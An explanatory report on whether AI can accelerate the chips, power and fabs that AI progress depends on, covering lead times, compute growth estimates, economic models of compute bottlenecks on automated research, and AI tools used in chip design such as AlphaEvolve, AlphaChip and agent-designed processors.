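# Whether AI Can Speed Up the Chips, Energy and Materials That AI Development Needs

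## What AI development needs besides software, and why it might hold AI back

Training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models requires data centres full of specialised chips. These depend on factories, power stations, mines, building crews, investors and planning authorities. Most of what AI systems now do well is *cognitive labour*, meaning work that a person could do entirely at a computer, such as research, design, planning and analysis. The question is whether chips, power and factories would arrive sooner if AI could do all of this work.

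If AI can speed up the production of the chips, energy and materials it needs, it could improve the equipment it runs on, and progress might feed on itself. Researchers call rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by AI systems that improve AI an *intelligence explosion*. Otherwise, the equipment becomes a *bottleneck*, an input so scarce that adding more of the others raises output little, and AI can advance only as fast as new equipment is built. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, put the chance above 50%.

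### The inputs and how they connect

*Compute* is the calculating capacity available for training AI models, running them and experimenting with them. It is the number of chips multiplied by how much each one can do, provided there is electricity to run them. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom's shipments of the TPU chips it supplies to Google rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and that the compute it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the largest already held over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

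Epoch AI tracks the supply of three inputs to AI chips: logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the calculating circuits; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds those circuits with data; and CoWoS, a packaging process that joins the two. A shortage of any one of them holds up the finished chip. The wafers come from factories called *fabs*. The most advanced fabs depend on *EUV machines*, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. A fab's useful output also depends on its *yield*, the share of its chips that work. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says supply is tightest for logic, memory and power. He expects ASML to be the leading constraint by 2030 and expects little trouble with power in the United States.

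All of this takes labour, capital and permission. Some of the labour is cognitive, and the rest is *physical labour*, work that moves or changes matter, whether people or robots do it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to invest roughly $760 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Permission includes construction permits, environmental reviews and grid connections.

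The deeper in this chain a shortage lies, the longer it takes to relieve. The *lead time* of an input is the delay between ordering it, or deciding to build it, and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough estimates for an AI company that wants more compute:

| What the company must do | Scale of investment in compute | Lead time |
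|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | close to none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing fab upgraded | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Have a new advanced fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb, based on these figures, is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The estimates describe typical projects, and a determined builder can work faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal.

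### How fast compute is growing now

The supply of compute is already growing fast, and any claim that AI would speed it up has to be measured against that growth. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, the rate was roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

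Sales matter this much because most of the world's AI chips were made recently. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if no chip ever wore out. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would make up about 84%. A lasting change in the pace of production would therefore noticeably change the total within a couple of years.

According to a later update from November 2026, however, the compute of all AI chips sold to date, counted in simple 8-bit calculations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because it also depends on memory and on the links between chips, where Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation improved most. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6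 раза* (2026), reports that Epoch expects this growth to slow because moving from the older H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied agent capacity per chip by eight, while the next step, to Rubin, should multiply it by about 2.2. The 4.6-fold figure is also a calculated potential, and when Epoch checked the method on an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

The growth in AI compute has come more from heavier spending than from better chips. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 49% a year. Over the same period, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's dataset rose sixteenfold, from about $4 billion to about $60 billion. Buyers cannot keep increasing their spending at that rate indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI also cannot keep expanding their compute faster than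 the world total, as they have done by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the two companies hold most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast the industry produces chips.

In *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who toured an Intel fab for the piece, reports that Intel's chief technology officer thinks existing chipmaking tools could at most double leading-edge wafer output. At the present pace of growth, that doubling would last nine months. Further growth would then have to come from more compute per wafer, wafers diverted from phones and other products, or new tools.

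### Three routes by which AI could improve AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that AI could speed up its own development. He imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", leading to an intelligence explosion. His argument relies entirely on design. He estimated that artificial copies of every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each, and mentioned that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". But he did not examine who would manufacture equipment such as chips, or how quickly.

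Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it back. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three feedback loops, each with its own built-in delay.

AI improves the software side of AI development by improving training algorithms, data and the techniques that refine a model after its main training. This requires AI to do the work of researchers at AI companies. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refining an existing model takes less time.

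**Better chip technology** means that each chip delivers more compute. In this route, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and ASML, and existing chip factories (fabs) make the better chips. Fabs need months to adopt a new technique and many more months to make a useful number of chips. The delay depends on the type of improvement. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but an improvement to EUV machines has no effect until ASML has built the new machines and a fab has installed them.

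AI and robots could increase chip production by mining and transporting the materials, then building and running the fabs. New fabs take years to build, and the machines that make fab equipment can take even longer.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens on computers inside the AI companies, which can record it and train AI on it. Much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice in other firms, and chip researchers must test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production would need advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI. Factories, which also have the longest delays, would therefore be the last to reach *full automation*, where AI and robots can do every task in a line of work without people.

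Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) treats the software route as the fastest and the hardest to govern because it needs no new chips or data centres. Researchers still need compute to test ideas, though. Some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer design behind today's language models, show their benefits only at large scale. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments could miss the next such idea.

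### The bottleneck argument and the reply to it

The bottleneck argument starts from that dependence on compute. Its proponents reason roughly as follows.

1. Better AI needs more compute, to train and run models and to test ideas for better software.
2. More compute needs chips, fabs, power plants and materials. Supplying these takes cognitive labour, but also physical labour, machines, money, permission and time.
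3. Cognitive labour is a poor substitute for the rest. No amount of planning stands in for a missing EUV machine.
4. Very capable AI makes cognitive labour abundant and leaves the other inputs about as scarce as they were.
5. So the scarce inputs set the pace of AI progress, however capable AI becomes.

In an interview summarised by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA in *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalls that even in 2024 the company's research was held back by the supply of chips and the networks connecting them, rather than by the number of engineers. He adds that an AI able to design a structure around the sun would still need bulldozers before it could build a bulldozer factory. The Korea Times cites the Manhattan Project, which spent 4% of its budget on Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, and 80% on the plants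 that produced uranium and plutonium. Those shares measure spending, not time. The plants were built within about three years, under wartime powers and with almost no limit on spending, so the case also shows how far a government can shorten a lead time when it wants to.

The opposing argument takes the same form.

1. More chips are only one source of progress. Better software gets more out of existing chips, and better chip technology gets more out of existing fabs.
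2. Part of every lead time is cognitive labour, such as design, scheduling and fault-finding, and abundant AI shortens that part.
3. AI that can do all cognitive labour can also design better robots, and robots can do physical labour.
4. Robots can build more robots and more factories. Physical labour then grows with its own output.
5. When raw materials run short, innovation makes up the difference, as it usually has in the past.
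6. So bottlenecks delay the speed-up without preventing it.

The disagreement is mainly about whether physical labour stays scarce. The bottleneck argument is strong while people do this work, because training electricians and assembling EUV machines take about as long as before. If robots take over, the argument's fourth premise no longer holds, and the remaining dispute is about materials, minimum process times and law. Epoch AI grants that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs, but it calls both very speculative and still expects longer lead times to slow the growth of compute. Both Epoch AI and Forethought could be right, because Epoch AI's forecast covers the next several years, while Forethought reasons about what becomes possible after full automation.

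### No speed-up, one speed-up, or growth that keeps accelerating

People who say AI will or will not "break the bottleneck" may mean any of three things, and the current growth rate helps distinguish them.

The first claim is that AI gives *no speed-up*. The compute sold each quarter would then keep doubling every nine months, if investors can sustain even that, and reach 16 times today's level after three years. This claim is hard to defend, at least for software. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the evaluation group METR studied the acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic since late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate does not cover chips and factories.

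On the second claim, AI gives a *one-time speed-up*. This can be a jump in level. A fourfold jump, for example, puts the world 18 months ahead of the old path, and it stays 18 months ahead. McGrew expects something like this, estimating that AI companies use their chips for research at about 35% of the best possible efficiency and that fully automated research could raise that to 90%. That is a gain of about 2.6 times, as much as the world's stock of AI compute now grows in a year, and afterwards the shortage of hardware limits progress again. A one-time speed-up can also be a lasting change of pace. If the doubling time fell to six months and stayed there, three years would bring a 64-fold increase.

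The third claim is that AI leads to *growth that keeps accelerating*, with each doubling quicker than the last. If successive doublings took nine months, then six, then four, and kept shrinking in that proportion, infinitely many would fit into 27 months, so some physical limit would have to end the process. Forethought tests whether a feedback loop behaves like this by asking whether doubling its inputs would more than double its output. If so, progress accelerates after full automation; otherwise, there is an initial burst that fades.

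Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. A four-year lead time for a new fab makes a sudden leap in chip production implausible, but it does not rule out slow growth that later accelerates. Forethought thinks robot-built production would very probably accelerate eventually, but it describes a scenario in which that production at first grows no faster than AI progressed in 2020–2024.

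## How a scarce input limits the gain from automated research

Forethought tests for accelerating growth by considering what happens when the inputs to research double, but automation does not double all of them. A company that automates its research can add cognitive labour as fast as it can run more copies of a model, but its compute for experiments grows only as fast as it can get chips. The gain therefore depends on how well additional cognitive labour can substitute for compute.

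### The production function and its ceiling

Economists describe such cases with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output, which here means the pace of research.
- L is cognitive labour.
- K is everything else that research needs, such as compute. Y, L and K all start at 1, so a value of 100 means a hundred times the starting level.
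- a is the weight of cognitive labour, between 0 and 1. At the start, 1% more labour raises output by a%. In a firm that keeps its costs as low as it can, a equals labour's share of spending.
- σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of other inputs, a firm raises its use of those inputs per worker by σ%.
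- ρ (rho) restates σ in a form that suits the algebra. It is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* when σ is above 1 and *complements* when it is below 1. Suppose that a is 0.7 and AI makes cognitive labour 100 times as abundant while K stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output after a 100-fold rise in L | Ceiling on output, however large L becomes |
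|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 25 | none |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 13.5 | 123 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.3 | 3.33 |

At σ = 1 the formula simplifies to L^0.7 × K^0.3, so with K fixed, 100 times as much labour produces about 25 times as much output. Output has no upper limit, but each doubling of labour raises it by only 62%.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term then drops out, and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K, which only more K can raise. For σ = 0.5, the ceiling is K/0.3, or about 3.33K.

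How soon the ceiling matters depends heavily on σ. Getting halfway to it takes a 2.3-fold increase in labour at σ = 0.5 but a 23,000-fold increase at σ = 0.8, so a ceiling may make little difference for a long time.

The same rule applies to time. Suppose a project lasts 36 months, with 12 months of cognitive work and 24 months of construction, deliveries and physical tests. If AI does the cognitive work ten times faster, the 12 months shrink to 1.2 and the project takes 25.2 months. Even with instant cognitive work, it would take 24 months, so the maximum speedup is 36/24, or 1.5. Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law, and it is equivalent to the production function with a = 1/3 and σ = 0.5. The rule assumes that the steps happen one after another. Faster planning saves less time if planning already overlaps with building. AI saves more if it can also shorten the other 24 months, and whether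 it can is the main question for a new fab.

### What economists have measured

Economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital are nearly always below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a literature review that argues for a mean of 0.3, a recent estimate of 0.4–0.5 by Young, and a range of 0.5–0.7 from Oberfield and Raval for US manufacturing. The same paper gives labour's share of income, which can stand in for *a*. This share averaged 65% in US private business from 1950 to 2023. Between 1987 and 2017 it averaged 59% in computer and electronics manufacturing and 53% in publishing, which includes software. At σ = 0.5, these shares put the ceiling between 2.1 and 2.9.

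The figures apply only loosely to AI labour. They count assembly workers as well as engineers as labour, so the weight of cognitive labour alone must be smaller. They count buildings and machines as capital, whereas an AI company is concerned with compute for experiments. The estimates also describe human workers, and a machine that can do a worker's whole job is a substitute for that worker even if past data show that labour and capital are complements. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that the two are complements today but treat the elasticity of substitution between them as something AI could change.

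Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is hard to substitute for another, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. Every task is then a *weak link*, meaning that if all the others had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

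Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence that σ is low. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The share should fall if computers and other inputs are complements, but the size of the fall fits a low σ less well. If computing power had grown a hundredfold relative to output, a fixed σ of 0.3 would have cut the share more than 40,000-fold. With the same growth, the actual fall of less than a third would imply a σ of about 0.93. Either computing is a much better substitute than a σ of 0.3 implies, or people kept finding new tasks for computers to do.

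Jones and Tonetti's model relies on the second explanation. They calculate that 87% of the growth in US productivity (output beyond what added labour and capital explain) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. So the ceiling holds for a given division of work between people and machines, and rises each time machines take over another task.

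Growth then depends on how fast the last tasks are automated. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

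### Compute and researchers inside AI companies

None of this measures AI research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Software seems to improve faster, so AI that improves software could overcome diminishing returns. But the paper measures research effort by the number of researchers. If progress also depended on the growing supply of compute, adding researchers alone would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

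Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ between compute and labour at leading AI companies. They start from an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and θ sets the scale. F is research effort, which the production function above computes from labour and research compute. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. φ determines how past progress affects further progress; if it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, so L grows with A.

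The condition for this loop to explode, with A growing without limit in a finite time, depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which earlier studies find possible. If σ equals 1, it is φ + aλ > 1. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and the condition becomes φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

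The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

The answer depends on what K means. When K is research compute, σ is estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies increased their use of it by more than the change in price, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes.

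In the alternative version, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, on the reasoning that a convincing test of an idea for a large model must be large. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same history gives a different result in this version because training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as buyers do when one of two complements becomes relatively more expensive.

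The near-zero result has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so under this assumption it never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which automatically produces part of the very close fit. In favour of the near-zero result, Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline model were correct, adding training compute would not have changed the estimate, but it did.

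The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is not secure either. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, stays above 1 when the data are limited to DeepMind (2.30), exclude 2024 (2.64) or start in 2020 (1.49), but it falls to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper calls these results qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would imply a ceiling on the gain from automated research. The margin of error around 0.89 does include 1. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

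Later evidence also casts doubt on the assumed ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. Such an error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time, and the companies have not published figures that would show whether it did. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

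### Is there a hard ceiling on software progress?

Some researchers borrow an estimate from manufacturing because there is no reliable one for AI research. Epoch AI did this in a blog post and argued that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He converts each elasticity into a maximum speed, which is how much faster AI software could improve than it does today if researchers became unlimited and compute stayed fixed. His figures assume a = 0.5. The last column below uses the same formula with a = 1/3.

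| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, a = 0.5 | Maximum speed, a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that it is below 30. He argues that unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every piece of software involved. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers. But Bob McGrew's estimate of a 2.6-fold gain in chip efficiency implies a far lower maximum, at least for improvements of that kind.

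The weight a matters as much as the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is about a third, Davidson's lower bound of −0.2 for ρ gives a maximum speed of 7.6, which he would reject as too low. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, a 100-fold rise in labour then speeds research up only 4.6-fold, compared with 25-fold in the earlier example. Someone who is sure that the maximum exceeds 30 can move ρ closer to zero, but that choice would then be based entirely on intuition about speed rather than on economic data.

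Some of his other objections concern the data. Studies typically observe changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods are closer to σ = 1, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. The history of computers supports him here. He adds that fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. That is harder to accept, because researchers who want to replace large experiments with small ones must first run large ones to check that the small ones predict their results.

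Davidson also points out that the estimates are based on the number of workers, not their ability. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would speed up sixfold if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. The ceiling applies even with infinitely many ordinary researchers (an infinite L), so better researchers can exceed it only by learning more from each experiment, which has the same effect as a larger K. They seem likely to do so up to a point, though the survey cannot show how much.

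Davidson's strongest objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world can run fell considerably, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute.

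This reply makes a σ near zero hard to believe, but it does not show that progress would continue with fixed compute. Training runs grew enormously over the same decade, and some algorithmic gains appear to need that growth. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithms for the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm has no benefit until someone has the compute to train a large enough model. Compute would then limit progress even if automated researchers could test every idea with little compute.

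Finally, Davidson argues that AI progress needs only one route that avoids compute-heavy experiments, such as better data or better tools around existing models. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. His objections give good reason to distrust a figure taken from factories, but they don't provide a measured one to replace it.

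### What the 2026 models add

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute, and show that it does when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
2. the gain in research effort from more capable AI;
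3. the gain in capability from better algorithms.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one measure of AI capability. With rough estimates of 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the gain from better algorithms, progress sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

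The paper estimates that the actual figure is about 9% per point, based on spreading the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. It describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, but also suggests that the gain per point has been increasing. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the gain per point, because each improvement in AI would then add less to research effort. The paper also describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can only double in efficiency.

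Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how the limit on research output can rise fast enough that it doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion. The model divides AI research into tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, and people do the tasks AI cannot. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers could produce alone. When it can do 90%, the limit is 366 times. An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation, but AI must keep taking over tasks fast enough and become efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply the labour.

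Tadepalli's central estimates meet both conditions, though they barely meet the one for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across the published evidence, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. The model also excludes compute for experiments and training, counting only the compute that runs automated researchers. It therefore tests whether AI can replace human researchers, but can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

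### From software to hardware

All these models hold compute fixed to isolate software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects several research sectors, so that discoveries in one help the others and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The paper reports that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation shows that software might need only a little help from other sectors, but it assumes that the automation in those sectors happens, which is disputed in fields such as chipmaking.

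Hardware research also needs physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), grant that laboratory equipment and slow tests would hold research back, but they still expect AI to produce a century of technological progress within a decade. They argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best possible experiments, and could replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. That last argument does not apply to chips, because a breakthrough in mathematics does not make up for a shortage of memory or packaging.

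Their estimate also depends on how much research must happen in sequence. In a footnote, they consider a model in which extra researchers quickly run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort speeds up technological progress about 13-fold, only slightly more than the tenfold they need. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once they also allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

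If compute limits software research, hardware becomes more valuable as cognitive labour grows. In the example with a = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, doubling K at the start raises output by 18%. After cognitive labour has grown 100-fold, the same doubling raises it by 96%. AI companies would then have a strong incentive to direct their automated researchers and their money towards chips and power, but that incentive would not make a fab quicker to build or an experiment quicker to run. The production function can be used to estimate what more hardware would be worth, but not whether AI can supply it any faster.

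## Designing better chips and better ways to make them

Better chip designs and better manufacturing processes both take years of cognitive labour. Chip designers can check almost everything in software, but process engineers have to run wafers through machines to find out whether an idea works.

| Step | Cognitive labour | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the chip's main units and how data moves between them | None before the chip exists |
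| Circuit design | Writing code that defines what the circuits do in each clock cycle | None |
| Verification | Checking that code against the specification | Optional runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire |
| Layout | Placing the circuits and routing the wires between them | None |
| Masks | Correcting the patterns so that they print properly | Test prints on wafers |
| Manufacturing process | Choosing the machine settings for every step | Test wafers |
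| Yield | Tracing defects to their causes | Production wafers, often in large numbers |

After layout, the design team sends the finished design to the factory, a step called the *tapeout*. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new leading-edge chip typically costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18–36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because a single tapeout can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a faulty circuit afterwards.

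### Better circuits and a disputed layout tool

AI has clearly improved some small arithmetic circuits. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. Google put the change into an upcoming TPU, subject to checks that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also reported that the system had found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The company did not say how much faster or smaller the TPU circuits became.

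In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed gains over human-designed baselines for its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs finished models for users. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists gains of 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a 4-bit dot-product unit and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator. The chip's matrix units became 10% smaller, so about 11% more of them can fit into the same area. That equals about three months of progress at the recent 49% annual rise in AI chip performance per dollar.

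The evidence on layout is less clear. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers presented a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns to place a chip's large blocks one at a time. Its reward depends on estimates of wire length, density and congestion. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans at least as good as human ones on all key measures.

Other researchers, some of them at Google, found that simulated annealing did better. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and, as it runs, accepts fewer and fewer changes that make the layout worse. AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not followed standard machine-learning practice, and that the outside tests had skipped the system's pre-training, used too little computing power and relied on outdated chip technology. *Nature* investigated the critics'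 complaints and published an addendum upholding the original paper.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since addressed most of those objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In the latest version, they started from Google's pre-trained model, doubled the suggested amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They used a commercial tool to measure the power, speed and area of the resulting layouts. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip while using far less computing power. The comparison covers the public version of the system, and as of November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code behind the original paper.

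Google replies that it has used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of TPU. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what another method would have produced. The gain also seems modest. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* found only one performance figure for AlphaChip, a 6.2% reduction in wire length. The essay also argues that AI's help will be limited because layout is NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known. But human designers face the same difficulty, and a working chip needs only a good approximate layout.

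The six hours cover only the placement of blocks. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* repeats the claim that AlphaChip cut development time from years to hours, but this cannot be true of a whole chip. Google's newest TPUs had been in development for two years, according to InformatiqueNews' *Google Cloud NEXT'26* (2026).

### Processors designed by AI agents

In 2026, several teams had AI agents design whole processors. Krishna and colleagues' agent, Design Conductor, produced a small processor called VerCore. The startup Architect Labs announced an AI chip called Redwood. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on a third processor, Frostbite.

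| Design | What people supplied | Performance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, March 2026 | A 219-word specification, manuals and software tools | About equal to a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011 | Simulation |
| Redwood, August 2026 | An architecture specification by two engineers | Projected 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano | FPGA |
| Frostbite, November 2026 | 25 test programs | 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor | Pre-silicon tests |

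The agent designed the VerCore processor in 12 hours. It wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, coded each module with its own tests and then compared the whole processor with Spike, a program that simulates what a correct processor of this type does. In one test, the third value that VerCore stored went to the wrong place. The agent traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump in the program, and proposed a fix. It later reworked the circuits to raise the clock speed, reaching 1.48 GHz, short of its 1.6 GHz target.

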